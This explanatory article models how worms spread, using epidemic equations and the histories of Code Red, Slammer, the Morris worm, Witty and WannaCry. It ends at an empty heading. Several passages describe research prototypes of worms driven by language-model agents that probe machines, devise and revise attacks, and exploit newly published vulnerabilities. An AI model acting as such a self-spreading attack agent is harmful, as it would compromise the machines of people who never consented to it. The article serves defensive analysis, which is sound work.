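# How fast and how long malware spreads: scripted worms compared with reasoning AI agents

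## What decides how fast a worm spreads and how many machines it can reach?

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network without a person's help. A virus, in the strict sense, adds its code to another program and spreads when a person runs that program. The word "worm" dates from 1982, when Shoch and Hupp of Xerox PARC applied it to harmless programs that moved between workstations doing maintenance. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues) traces the choice to a "tapeworm" program in a John Brunner novel. The first well-known worm to break into machines appeared in 1988 and infected several thousand of them.

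To get into a machine, a worm needs a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an outsider make the machine do something its owner did not intend, such as run the outsider's program. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw. A patch is a software update that fixes the flaw, and it protects only the machines where it is installed. The machines that a given worm can infect at a given time are its vulnerable pool.

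Many worms find new victims by scanning, which means sending probes to many network addresses. *Modeling the Spread of Active Worms*, by Chen, Gao and Kwiat, describes the cycle. An infected machine probes an address. If the machine there has the flaw the worm exploits, the worm breaks in and copies itself across, and the new machine starts scanning too. If the address is unused or the machine lacks the flaw, nothing happens.

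Such a worm is scripted, meaning it uses only the attack methods its author gave it until the author updates them. A reasoning agent instead plans a step, acts, reads the result and changes its plan. It consists of a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text, which can write instructions and code) connected to tools such as a command line. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe a worm driven by such an agent, which they built and ran on an isolated test network.

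### Growth in a fixed pool

The mathematics of worms comes from the study of infectious disease. Let N be the number of machines in the vulnerable pool and I the number infected so far. Let K, the contact rate, be the number of new machines that one infected machine infects per unit of time while almost all of the pool is still uninfected. The simplest model is then

dI/dt = K I (1 − I/N)

The left side is the rate of new infections. On the right, K I is what that rate would be if every vulnerable machine the worm found were still uninfected. The factor 1 − I/N is the share of the pool that is still uninfected. When the worm holds half the pool, half of the vulnerable machines it finds are already infected, so each infected machine causes new infections at half the initial rate.

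Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, derived this equation to describe Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001. A K of about 1.8 per hour fitted the first outbreak reasonably well. They assumed that N was constant, that K was the same for every infected machine, that the worm picked targets entirely at random, and that no machine was ever cleaned.

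While I is small compared with N, the last factor is close to 1 and I grows as e^(Kt). The number of infected machines therefore doubles every

ln 2 / K

units of time. The equation also has an exact solution for the whole course of the outbreak, the logistic curve:

I/N = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

T is the time when the worm has infected half the pool. If the outbreak starts from one machine at time zero, e^(KT) = N − 1, so T is very nearly ln(N)/K. After T, the curve flattens as the worm runs out of clean machines, a stage called saturation.

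K itself depends on how the worm looks for targets. The older and still common kind of internet address is a 32-bit number, which gives 2^32 possible addresses, about 4.3 billion. A probe sent to a random address lands on a machine in the pool with probability N/2^32. If each infected machine sends r probes per second, then

K = rN / 2^32

per second, a formula that both Moore and colleagues and Chen and colleagues use. It also clears up a remark by Staniford and colleagues that can mislead. They note that the speed at which a worm takes over its pool depends only on K and not at all on the number of machines. That is true of the equation, but for a worm that probes at random the number of machines is already inside K.

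### An invented worm

Suppose 100,000 machines on the internet have a certain flaw, and a worm sends 10 random probes per second from each machine it infects. About one probe in 43,000 finds a vulnerable machine, so the first infected machine takes about 72 minutes, on average, to find its first victim. K is 0.84 per hour. The number of infected machines doubles about every 50 minutes, which is less than 72 because each victim starts probing too. The worm reaches half the vulnerable machines after about 14 hours.

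The worm takes more than eight of those 14 hours to infect its first thousand machines, one percent of the pool. It reaches half the pool five and a half hours later, and 99 percent after another five and a half.

The table shows what happens when the author changes the probing speed, or the world changes the size of the pool.

| Pool (N) | Probes per second (r) | Doubling time | Time to half the pool | Most machines it can infect |
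|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 50 minutes | 13.7 hours | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 5 minutes | 1.4 hours | 100,000 |
| 50,000 | 10 | 99 minutes | 25.8 hours | 50,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 50 minutes | 11 hours | 10,000 |

Probing ten times faster makes the outbreak ten times shorter but adds no machines to the total. Halving the pool of vulnerable machines, as a half-finished patching campaign would, doubles the doubling time and halves the number of machines the worm can reach. The worm in the last row doubles exactly as fast as the first one but can reach only a tenth as many machines. An observer who sees only the early growth can't tell the two apart, so early reports of an outbreak reveal little about how many machines it will reach.

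When Code Red started spreading again in August 2001 with the same code, the fitted K had dropped to 0.7 per hour because owners had fixed many of the machines, leaving a smaller pool to infect.

### Adding removal

In the simple model an infected machine stays infected for ever. Kermack and McKendrick (1927), in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*, had already dealt with the more realistic case for human disease, in which people recover or die and stop passing the infection on. For a worm, removal means that somebody cleans, patches or disconnects the infected machine. If γ is the removal rate, the share of infected machines that drop out per unit of time, and S is the number of machines still clean and still open to attack, then

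dI/dt = K I S/N − γ I

The first term is the same as before, and the second subtracts the machines that drop out. The number of infected machines grows only while K S/N is larger than γ, which matters a great deal for a slow worm. Kermack and McKendrick also concluded that an epidemic generally ends before it has used up the susceptible population, which had not been obvious. Once few enough susceptible machines remain, each infected machine is more likely to drop out than to infect another, and the outbreak dies down while some vulnerable machines are still clean.

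Suppose the invented worm, with its 100,000 machines and 10 probes per second, now faces cleanup: an infection lasts two and a half hours on average (γ = 0.4 per hour), and a cleaned machine is immune. The doubling time lengthens from 50 minutes to 95. The worm eventually infects about 82,000 of the 100,000 machines, but no more than about 17,000 are infected at once. "Machines infected" can therefore mean either the running total or the number infected at the peak, and it is not always clear which one a published count refers to.

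The assumption that cleaned machines are immune is a poor one for some malware. Serazzi and Zanero point out in *Computer Virus Propagation Models* that Code Red lived only in a machine's memory, so a reboot removed the worm but left the machine open to reinfection until it was patched or protected by some blocking measure. Where machines are usually cleaned but not patched, an outbreak may not die out and can instead settle at a level where new infections balance cleanups.

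### What the equations leave out

Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, found that both models omit two effects. Owners also patch machines that the worm has not yet reached, which shrinks the pool during the outbreak. The worm's own probes can also overload routers, the devices that pass traffic between networks, so K falls as I rises. After adding both effects to their equations, they concluded that Code Red had infected roughly 60 percent of the vulnerable servers online by the time the simple model predicted near saturation. Because they chose the parameters to fit the data, a good match is weaker evidence for their model.

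Real networks are also uneven. Firewalls hide many machines from the outside, and Serazzi and Zanero cite research in which up to 5 percent of the address space in use was unreachable from various parts of the internet. Some worms exploit this unevenness by probing addresses near the infected machine more often than distant ones. Studies disagree on whether this helps. Staniford and colleagues judged the tactic quite successful, partly because it lets a worm that has got past a firewall spread quickly inside. In the model of Chen and colleagues, worms that use it spread more slowly than worms that probe at random.

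Luck also affects how fast a worm spreads. The equations describe an average outbreak, but a worm that happens to find a few victims early stays ahead of that average for the rest of its run. Moore and colleagues simulated 100 outbreaks of a worm like Code Red. After four hours the worm had infected 55 percent of the pool on average, and no more than 80 percent in 95 of the runs. Zou and colleagues also ran 100 simulations, but their highest and lowest curves were never more than 0.227 percent of the pool apart. This is probably because they started with ten infected machines and gave each the same initial interval between finds, which removes most of the early luck. Moore and colleagues let every probe hit or miss by chance, which is closer to how an outbreak begins.

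For reasoning agents, the simple model's most important omission is the time an infection takes. It assumes a machine starts infecting others the instant the worm arrives, or even slightly before, because the equation allows fractions of a machine. Chen and colleagues built a stepwise model in which a machine must be fully infected before it can infect others. In one comparison, with 10,000 machines, 5 new infections per infected machine per step and no patching, the ordinary equation levelled off at 8,000 infected machines and the stepwise one at about 4,750. Serazzi and Zanero saw very little benefit in the stepwise approach for large outbreaks, and they are probably right for a worm that needs a second or two per victim.

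An agent may need far longer. According to AFP's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic expect that a worm running a small language model on household devices would take days to copy itself. They call this estimate rough because it rests on one type of gadget and one past network of hijacked devices. The formula rN/2^32 does not give K for such a worm, because finding an address to attack takes moments while the attack and the copying take days. K is instead roughly one divided by the replication time, the time an infected machine needs to produce one more working copy. Suppose that time is two days and the pool is again 100,000. The ordinary equation then gives a doubling time of 33 hours, and the worm reaches half the pool after 23 days. If each new copy has to be complete before it starts work, the doubling time is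 the full two days and the worm takes about a month to reach half the pool.

### What fixes the size of the pool

Another simplification in all of these models is that the pool of vulnerable machines never grows. This is nearly true for a scripted worm between updates, because its author chose the exploits and N is the number of reachable machines that have one of those holes. Guan and colleagues observe that every worm so far has carried a fixed set of exploits, so patching those holes has been enough to interrupt its spread. That works only where owners install the patches. When the WannaCry worm spread in 2017, a patch for the hole it used had been available for months.

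The agent that Guan and colleagues built inspects each machine, devises an attack for it and revises the attack if it fails. For such an agent, N counts every reachable machine with at least one weakness that the agent can find and use, and the weakness can differ from one machine to the next. Suppose 100,000 machines share one hole and half of them also have a second fault, such as a password that nobody ever changed. Once everyone has patched the shared hole, a scripted worm written for it has no targets left, but a capable agent still has 50,000.

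That pool is also limited to machines with faults that the language model is good enough to exploit. *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a prototype that targets published but unpatched vulnerabilities, badly configured systems and common types of weakness, and does not need to be able to discover new holes. But its N can rise during an outbreak without anyone rewriting the worm, because the agent can read new security notices. It exploited three vulnerabilities this way that became public only after its model's training had ended.

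That N is hard to estimate for an ordinary company network. Trevor Horwitz, security chief at the firm TrustNet, argues in TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* that inconsistent configurations, old systems and security tools make real networks harder to spread through than a laboratory one. Guan and colleagues planted the weaknesses in their test network, so their results don't show how many an agent would find elsewhere.

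## How did Code Red and Slammer spread, and why did they fade?

The spread of Code Red and Slammer is well recorded because both worms probed random addresses. Each block of addresses receives a fixed share of the probes, so researchers can watch a block with few or no real machines and estimate the total from the probes that arrive there. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown watched a block covering a 256th of the address space and two smaller ones. They counted an address as infected once it had sent at least two probes to machines that did not exist.

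### Two outbreaks

Code Red attacked Microsoft's web server software. Microsoft had released a patch on 26 June 2001, more than three weeks before the main outbreak. An early version of the worm appeared in mid-July and spread slowly, because a coding error gave every copy the same addresses to probe. A corrected version started at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July. By midnight, when its code made it stop spreading, it had infected more than 359,000 machines, and at its peak it infected over 2,000 a minute. About 44 percent were in the United States. When the worm returned in August, the number of active machines rose at about eight each morning, local time, and fell as people went home. Moore and colleagues suspect that many of the infected machines were office computers whose users did not know they were running a web server.

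Slammer, also called Sapphire, attacked Microsoft's SQL Server database software. A researcher had found the flaw in July 2002, and Microsoft had issued a patch before the flaw became public. The worm appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour and treat that as a minimum. They estimate that Slammer infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. After about three minutes, its copies were together sending more than 55 million probes a second.

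Slammer did nothing except spread, but its traffic disrupted cash machines, flights and an emergency call centre in Washington State. APNIC's *Slammer* (2023), a retrospective on the blog of the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, describes the day as the closest the commercial internet has come to total meltdown. Moore and colleagues, however, report that most of the large backbone networks appeared to stay stable. Most of the trouble was at the edges of the network, where a few infected machines could fill a site's whole connection or crash its network equipment.

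### Why Slammer was so much faster

Code Red had to open a connection to a machine before attacking it, as a web browser does. It sent a short request to a random address and waited for an answer, but most such addresses never answer. According to Zou and colleagues, each copy ran 99 probing threads (parts of a program that work in parallel), and each thread waited up to 21 seconds before trying another address. If every attempt had taken the full 21 seconds, an infected machine would have tried 99/21, or about 4.7, addresses per second. Some machines refuse a connection at once, which frees the thread sooner, so the real rate was probably a little higher. A faster internet line would hardly have helped, because the worm was latency-limited, meaning that its speed depended mainly on how long it waited for answers.

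Slammer exploited a flaw in SQL Server that let a single 404-byte packet probe a machine, infect it and deliver a copy of the worm, without first opening a connection. An infected machine sent packets to one address after another without waiting for replies. Its sending rate was limited only by the capacity of its line, which makes Slammer a bandwidth-limited worm. Weaver, Staniford and colleagues calculated in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* that a machine could send about 280 probes per second with an upload speed of one megabit per second, and 28,000 with a hundred. Early in the outbreak, infected machines across the internet averaged about 4,000 probes per second.

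According to the same slides, Code Red sent about 6 probes per second. Slammer therefore probed nearly 700 times faster, but it had about a fifth as many vulnerable hosts to infect. By the formula K = rN/2^32, its contact rate was about 140 times higher.

### How fast the numbers doubled

The usual published doubling times are 37 minutes for Code Red and 8.5 seconds for Slammer, but the Code Red figure is probably a mistake. In their Code Red study, Moore and colleagues compared the outbreak with a model curve with a growth rate K of 1.6 per hour, and Staniford and colleagues fitted a K of 1.8. The doubling time is ln 2 / K, so these rates give 26 and 23 minutes. Dividing an hour by 1.6 gives 37.5 minutes, the average time an infected machine needs to find one victim, and somebody seems to have mistaken this for the doubling time. The slides by Weaver and colleagues put the doubling time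 at about 40 minutes, but 6 probes per second in a pool of 359,000 machines give 23 minutes.

The timing of the outbreak also favours the shorter doubling time. If infections doubled every 37 minutes, a worm starting from one machine would need more than 11 hours to infect half the pool, so Code Red would have reached the halfway point at about 21:30 UTC. On the two curves, the halfway point falls at 16:00 and at about 17:00. To reach it that early at the slower pace, the worm would have needed a hundred or more infected machines at the start. The peak would also have been about 1,700 new infections a minute, lower than the 2,000-plus that the monitors recorded.

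One measurement doesn't fit either figure. Moore, Shannon and Brown observed about 11 probes per second from each infected machine, which would mean doubling in less than 13 minutes. They may have been counting packets, which outnumber the addresses a machine tries because computers usually repeat a connection request that gets no answer.

The Slammer figures have a similar problem, and it is harder to say which is right. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, the first analysis by Moore, Paxson and colleagues, gives a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, plus or minus one. That makes K about 0.08 per second, or 4.9 per minute, and a worm starting from one machine would infect half of 75,000 machines in about 2.3 minutes. But the paper also states that each copy could at first infect 7 machines per minute, and treats the two figures as equivalent. With a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, 7 is the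 number of doublings per minute, not K. If K was 7 per minute, the worm doubled about every 6 seconds.

Slammer's probing speed supports a doubling time of 8.5 seconds. At 4,000 probes per second from each infected machine, the worm would double that fast in a pool of about 88,000 vulnerable machines, which is plausible because the count of 75,000 is only a minimum. The chart in the magazine version, *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003), instead has a fitted growth rate, K, of 6.7, apparently per minute, which would mean doubling about every 6 seconds. The difference hardly matters to anyone trying to stop the worm.

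| | Code Red, July 2001 | Slammer, January 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines infected | over 359,000 | at least 75,000 |
| Size of what it sent | about 4,000 bytes | 404 bytes |
| Probes per second per machine | about 6 | about 4,000 |
| Published doubling time | 37 minutes | 8.5 seconds |
| Doubling time from the fitted K | 23 to 26 minutes | about 6 seconds |
| Time to half the pool, using the published doubling time | 11 hours | 2.3 minutes |
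| Time to half the pool, using the fitted K | 7 to 8 hours | 1.6 to 1.7 minutes |

### Why growth slowed early

In the simple model growth slows only because the worm runs out of clean machines, and the number of infected machines never falls. On 19 July 2001 the probes arriving at two monitored networks fell during the last five hours before midnight. Zou and colleagues built their model, with its added patching and congestion, to explain this, and called it the two-factor model. They split the pool N into four groups:

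- S, the machines that are clean and still vulnerable
- I, the machines that are infected and spreading the worm
- R, the machines that people cleaned or disconnected after infection
- Q, the machines that people patched before the worm reached them

With J = I + R for all the machines ever infected, the model is

dI/dt = K(t) I S/N − γ I

dR/dt = γ I

dQ/dt = m S J/N

K(t) = K₀ (1 − I/N)^η

The first two equations describe an ordinary epidemic with removal. In the third, owners patch faster as J grows, because more infections mean more publicity, and more slowly as fewer unpatched machines remain. The fourth describes the congestion effect, and η sets its strength.

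Zou and colleagues used a pool of one million machines, a starting rate K₀ of 0.8, a removal rate γ of 0.05, a patching rate m of 0.06 and an η of 3. In this version of the model, growth begins to slow when the worm has infected only about half the pool, and the number of machines still spreading it peaks and then drops. That curve closely matched the number of addresses seen probing each hour from noon to midnight.

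The evidence for the two factors is unequal. The evidence for congestion is mainly a router manufacturer's reports that the flood of odd addresses had filled the memory of some small routers and made them restart. Nobody measured how much that slowed the worm. Yet an η of 3 is a strong assumption, because K falls to 42 percent of its starting value when a quarter of the pool is spreading the worm, and to an eighth when half is.

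The removal of infected machines is a better-supported explanation. Zou and colleagues count more than 150,000 infected machines that had stopped showing activity before midnight. Some of them may only have seemed to stop, because from 16:30 UTC the monitoring of the largest address block relied on a sample of the traffic. CAIDA, the San Diego research group that collected the data, is inconsistent about how many machines were patched, rebooted or filtered during the day. Its published paper says "a few", while its web page says "many".

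The model attributes the drop in probes to patching and congestion. It leaves out people switching off their computers for the night, which may explain part of the drop. The drop began at 20:00 UTC, four in the afternoon on the American east coast, and the August data show infected machines disappearing at the end of the working day.

The probing rate gives a rough check on how much of the pool was left. If K was 1.8 per hour and each machine tried at least 4.7 addresses per second, the pool held at most about 460,000 machines, and the 359,000 infected by midnight were at least about 78 percent of it. That makes a large uninfected remainder at midnight unlikely, but it doesn't settle whether Zou and colleagues were right to put the share at 60 percent five hours earlier.

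Congestion clearly slowed Slammer. Its recorded probe rate followed the simple model for about 40 seconds, then abruptly levelled off. At 4,000 probes per second each, about 14,000 machines could produce the maximum of 55 million per second. The other 60,000 or so victims added almost nothing to the total, because new copies competed with old ones for the same bandwidth. Congestion ended the exponential growth but saved few machines. At 55 million random probes per second, each address received one about every 78 seconds on average, so even if networks dropped many of them, Slammer would still reach most of the remaining vulnerable machines within minutes.

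### What people could do in the time available

Early in the Code Red outbreak, an hour's delay in responding let the number of infected machines grow five- or sixfold. But people still had hours to reboot, patch or disconnect machines, and some did.

Slammer could have doubled more than 400 times in the same hour if the internet had been big enough. Many sites were blocking its traffic within an hour. The worm started spreading when it was Friday night in the United States, and Weaver and colleagues date the substantial response to two or three hours later. They estimate that defenders had between 30 seconds and a minute to act. Moore and colleagues conclude that the blocking relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because it began long after the worm had infected almost every vulnerable machine.

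Even so, the conditions for blocking were ideal, because Slammer's packets were easy to recognise and used a port (a numbered channel for one kind of traffic) that most sites could close to the outside without losing anything important. Moore and colleagues point out that if the worm had used the port for web traffic, blocking that port might have done more harm than the worm. Only patches installed beforehand or automatic defences could have reduced the number of victims of a worm this fast.

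### How Code Red declined

Code Red was programmed not to spread between 20 July and 1 August. To see whether owners patched their machines during the pause, Moore, Shannon and Brown tested a random 10,000 of the 359,000 infected machines each day. From 24 to 31 July the patched share rose by an average of 1.5 percent a day. The threat was well known by then. *Prepare for Code Red to rear its head again* (Jackson, 2001) reported a warning from the CERT Coordination Center, a federally funded American security organisation, that gave the hour when the worm was expected to return. Microsoft's patch had been downloaded more than a million times by 1 August.

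The worm did return that day, and by midnight the monitors had counted about 275,000 infected addresses. Patching sped up only after that, and the patched share rose from 32 to 64 percent during August. By 14 August it was 66 percent in the United Kingdom and 60 percent in the United States, but only 20 percent in South Korea and 13 percent in China. Moore and colleagues saw this as a failure to get warnings to countries where people don't speak English. Some internet providers temporarily blocked web traffic to and from their customers rather than wait for them to patch.

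Staniford and colleagues inferred from the drop in K that owners had fixed more than half the machines before 1 August, but the survey found about a third patched. The survey counted only machines that responded, so it missed those whose owners had turned off the web server or put it behind a filter. The worm could not reach those machines either, which probably explains part of the gap.

On 4 August an unrelated worm, Code Red II, started using the same hole. It competed with Code Red for machines and held it back until 1 October, when Code Red II's own code shut it down. Code Red kept returning every month. *Nimda Infections and code red resurgence* (Fulton, 2001) described the cycle as seen from a university network in New Zealand. The worm went dormant from about the 20th, and reboots cleared many infections during the break. The first new attack arrived around the 10th, and by mid-month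 there were two or three an hour.

Staniford and colleagues found that the returns were growing stronger and could not explain why. One possibility they raise is that Windows 2000 Server installed the vulnerable web server by default, so every new installation without the patch added a machine the worm could infect. IT World Canada quotes a security architect at Arbor Networks who saw similar monthly growth in machines infected with "Code Red 2", a name that could mean either the corrected version of Code Red or the unrelated Code Red II.

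Counting addresses over a long period can overstate the number of infected machines, because many home connections receive a new address every so often. Between 2 and 16 August, Moore, Shannon and Brown saw two million addresses spreading Code Red, but never more than 143,000 in any ten minutes. Arbor's total of about 5 million addresses for Code Red, "Code Red 2" and another worm, Nimda, probably includes many machines several times.

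### Slammer's long tail

Slammer spread within minutes but took more than a decade to fade. In 2003 and 2004, 20,000 to 30,000 addresses a day were probing its port, according to DShield, a project that collects firewall logs from many networks (Ullrich, 2016, *Take Back Wednesday?*). In 2010 it was still one of the biggest sources of security alerts (Liston, 2010, *Cyber Security Awareness Month Activity*). Its traffic suddenly dropped on 9 and 10 March 2011. The security company Kaspersky saw the same drop in its own data, and Shortt (2011), in *Port 1434*, could only list guesses about the cause, including the Japanese earthquake that week.

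By November 2016, Slammer was down to about 50 addresses a day. In the same week, the security company Check Point reported a "massive surge" in Slammer attacks, according to SiliconANGLE (2017). Both can be true, because a single infected machine with a fast connection sends thousands of probes per second, so the number of attacks is a poor measure of the number of infected machines.

Like Code Red, Slammer existed only in memory, and F-Secure warned at the time that a rebooted machine would soon be reinfected unless it was patched. Such a worm can persist as long as each infected machine infects, on average, more than one new machine before its next reboot. If owners reboot once a month, a Slammer copy on a slow line, sending 280 probes per second, needs only about six reachable unpatched machines on the internet. With so few, chance would soon end the outbreak, but a few dozen could sustain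 it for a long time. Code Red, at 6 probes per second, would need about 280.

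## Which built-in flaws and limits stopped fast worms?

Code Red stopped spreading at midnight on 19 July 2001 because it was programmed to. Other fast worms also contained deliberate limits or programming mistakes. Some of these stopped an outbreak, while others made surprisingly little difference.

### The Morris worm's surplus copies

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released his worm on 2 November 1988, when the internet had about 60,000 computers. It attacked two makes of machine running versions of Unix. It could break in several ways, including by guessing passwords, so closing one hole did not keep it out.

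A second copy on the same machine adds nothing to a worm's reach and uses up processing time, so Morris included a check in his worm. Each new copy looked for another copy on the machine, and if it found one, one of the two, chosen at random, would quit. But Spafford (1989) explains in *The Internet Worm* that one copy in seven skipped the check and never quit. Spafford suggests that Morris may have wanted to prevent administrators from running a fake copy to make the real ones shut down.

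At a rate of one in seven, a machine that the worm infected 70 times would have ended up with about ten permanent copies, even if the rest of the check had worked. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, found several timing faults in the check. When copies arrived within 5 to 20 seconds of one another, some could escape it for good. On a slow or busy machine, the exchange between two copies could time out, and then both kept running. Overload therefore produced more surplus copies, which made the overload worse.

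At first, reinfection helped the worm, because a machine running several copies attacked others faster. It also made the worm easy to notice. Some machines became so overloaded that they failed, and the MIT Media Lab disconnected from the network because the worm was using up the computers its staff needed. Eichin and Rochlis consider the reinfection flaws critical to the worm's eventual failure. That seems right, since the worm destroyed no data and had features meant to hide it, so it might otherwise have gone unnoticed for longer. By 5 a.m. the next morning, a group at Berkeley had worked out a first set of countermeasures. Spafford found nothing in the code that could halt the spread, and nobody released a corrected version.

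### Code Red's seed and calendar

Programs usually calculate "random" numbers from a starting value called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. The first version of Code Red used a fixed seed, so every copy worked through the same hundred sequences of addresses, according to Staniford and colleagues. Each newly infected machine started at the beginning and probed machines that earlier copies had already tried. Only the copy that had got furthest reached new addresses, so the number of victims grew linearly instead of doubling repeatedly. If the invented worm with 100,000 vulnerable machines and 10 probes per second had this fault, it would have about a dozen victims after 14 hours instead of 50,000.

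The fault also helped Moore and colleagues distinguish the worm from ordinary scanning, because the infected machines all probed the same 23 addresses in the large block the researchers were watching. The first three machines to probe the block were not on the worm's list of targets, so the worm's author had probably started it on those machines.

The corrected version that caused the large outbreak a week later was nearly identical, except that its seed varied. Both versions spread only from the 1st to the 19th of each month, then attacked the White House website for some days and went dormant. In July, this limit took effect only after the worm had infected most of the machines it could infect.

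The calendar limit failed on some machines because each copy of the worm read the date from its machine's clock, and some clocks were wrong. Staniford and colleagues conclude that these machines kept the worm alive until 1 August, when it could infect the others again. Code Red II did stop on its end date, but somebody later released that worm again with an end date in October 2003, and then again in January 2004.

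### Slammer's arithmetic

Slammer calculated each new address x′ from the previous one, x, by the rule

x′ = (a x + b) mod 2^32

where "mod 2^32" means the remainder after dividing by 2^32. With the a and b that the author apparently intended, the sequence would run through all 4.3 billion addresses before repeating. Moore and colleagues found two mistakes in how the program set b. As a result b was always a multiple of 4, and with this a, that means the last two binary digits of x never change. Each copy could therefore reach at most a quarter of all addresses, and some copies were stuck in much shorter loops.

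Weaver and colleagues concluded that the bugs in Slammer's random number generator did not limit its spread much. Each copy took its seed from the number of milliseconds since the machine had started, so different copies began in different loops. The chance of starting in a given loop was proportional to its length, so the copies together covered the addresses about evenly. Most copies also had no time to run out of targets. A copy sending 4,000 probes per second would need three days to cover a quarter of the address space, and Slammer infected most of the vulnerable machines in ten minutes.

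Slammer's mistakes had some effect inside local networks, because many copies could never probe the machines next to them. They caused more trouble for researchers, because many infected machines never probed the monitored addresses. This is one reason the count of 75,000 victims is only a minimum. If Slammer had also used a fixed seed, as the first Code Red did, it could not have reached large parts of the internet, however many machines it infected.

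### Why rebooting was not enough

Code Red and Slammer ran only in memory, so a reboot removed them but did not fix the vulnerability they had used. The Morris worm also deleted its files from the disk once it was running. Pat Wilson, a network security manager quoted by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, called Code Red "exquisitely coded for maximum annoyance but minimum damage", since it altered no files.

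The more infected machines were probing, the sooner a rebooted machine caught the worm again. If there are I infected machines and each sends r probes per second to random addresses, any given address receives a probe every 2^32/(I r) seconds on average. With 300,000 machines sending 6 probes per second each, that is about every 40 minutes. Moore and colleagues report that on 19 July Code Red infected many machines while their owners were installing the patch.

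The simple model shows what this does to a whole outbreak. If cleaned machines become vulnerable again at once, then

dI/dt = K I (1 − I/N) − γ I

and the number of infected machines settles where I/N = 1 − γ/K. Code Red's K was about 1.8 per hour. If owners had rebooted every infected machine once a day on average (γ = 1/24 per hour) and done nothing else, about 98 percent of the pool would have stayed infected while the worm was active. To keep even half the pool clean, they would have had to reboot each infected machine after a little over an hour. A patch, by contrast, takes a machine out of the pool for good.

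The same thing happened on a small scale in 1988, when staff at MIT's Statistics Center tried for some time to clear the Morris worm from their workstations but the machines kept reinfecting one another. The remedy was to close the security holes or disconnect the machines before cleaning them.

Code Red II did not have this weakness. It survived a restart, and in fact restarted the machine itself a day after infecting it.

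### Witty destroyed its own hosts

Witty appeared on 19 March 2004 and attacked firewall products made by Internet Security Systems, one day after the company announced the flaw it exploited. Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, put the number of vulnerable machines at about 12,000. After every 20,000 packets it sent, a copy overwrote a randomly chosen piece of the machine's disk, so the machines that spread Witty fastest were also damaged fastest. The average infected machine sent 357 packets per second and damaged its disk about once a minute, while a machine on a slow line, sending 11 per second, did so about every half hour.

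Twelve hours after the start, half the infected machines were inactive. Shannon and Moore believe disk damage was the main reason, although networks were also filtering the traffic and owners were cleaning machines. They did not measure how much each contributed.

Witty's damage to its hosts came too late to prevent many infections. The worm lost half its infected machines in 12 hours, a removal rate of about 0.06 per hour. With 12,000 vulnerable machines and each copy sending 357 probes per second, its initial growth rate K was about 3.6 per hour, some 60 times higher. Monitors saw 110 infected machines in the first ten seconds, far too many for one copy to have found by chance, so the worm's author had either a list of targets or machines already under control. Witty reached most of the vulnerable machines in about 45 minutes.

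The damage Witty did to infected machines shortened the worm's life. A machine that no longer starts can't spread the worm or be rebooted and infected again. A security company predicted at the time, in an analysis quoted in eWeek's *Fast-Moving Worm Crashes Computers*, that Witty would disappear along with the machines it had infected. The overwriting that caused the damage was deliberate, so it wasn't a mistake that a later version could fix.

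### WannaCry's domain name

WannaCry spread on 12 May 2017 through a flaw in Windows file sharing. It encrypted the files on each machine and demanded payment to restore them, disrupting hospitals in Britain and many other victims. MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) is the account of Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped it.

Hutchins ran a sample that afternoon and noticed that it tried to contact an unregistered web domain. He registered the domain at once, as he had several thousand others in the previous year, because malware often takes its orders from such domains. He pointed it at a sinkhole, a server that records connections from infected machines, and started mapping the outbreak.

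Hutchins did not yet know that registering the domain had stopped the worm. A colleague who read the code told him it had triggered the encryption, while another researcher posted that it had stopped the worm. Hutchins tested both claims by running the sample twice. Nothing happened when it could reach the domain, but it encrypted his test machine when he blocked the connection. The program tried to contact the domain before doing anything else and quit if it got an answer.

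Once Hutchins registered the domain, new copies that could reach it neither encrypted files nor spread. The registration did not restore files already encrypted or protect machines whose networks blocked the connection. The protection also depended on Hutchins's sinkhole servers staying online, and they came close to their maximum load that afternoon.

Nobody outside the group that wrote WannaCry knows for certain why the check was there. One theory is that the group wanted a kill switch. Hutchins thinks it was a clumsy attempt to detect analysis. Some test environments answer requests for any domain, even one that doesn't exist, so an answer would suggest that a researcher was running the program. When he registered the domain, he made the whole internet look like a test environment to the worm. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) points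 out that researchers register such domains so often that somebody was bound to register this one.

Three days later, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reported a new sample that differed only in the domain it checked. The company registered that domain too and soon saw about one connection per second. Hutchins had warned that nothing prevented the attackers from removing the check, so patching was still the lasting protection.

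### Why a released worm keeps its mistakes

Whoever writes a scripted worm has to foresee every condition it will meet on machines they have never seen. Morris misjudged how often his worm would revisit the same machine. Code Red's author did not allow for wrong clocks, and WannaCry's authors apparently did not expect a stranger to buy the domain the worm checked. Copies that are already running keep executing the code they arrived with, unless the author built in a way to update them beforehand. The author can release a corrected version, but it has to find its victims all over again, and by then some owners have patched.

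Even so, flaws saved fewer machines than these examples might suggest. Code Red's fixed random seed kept its first outbreak small, and WannaCry's kill-switch check stopped an outbreak that was still growing. But Code Red's calendar and Witty's disk damage mattered mainly after most of the vulnerable machines were infected. The record probably understates how often flaws stop worms, because a worm that a bug stops on its first day leaves little to study. The first Code Red, for example, might have been forgotten if the second had not followed.

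### Would a reasoning agent escape these flaws?

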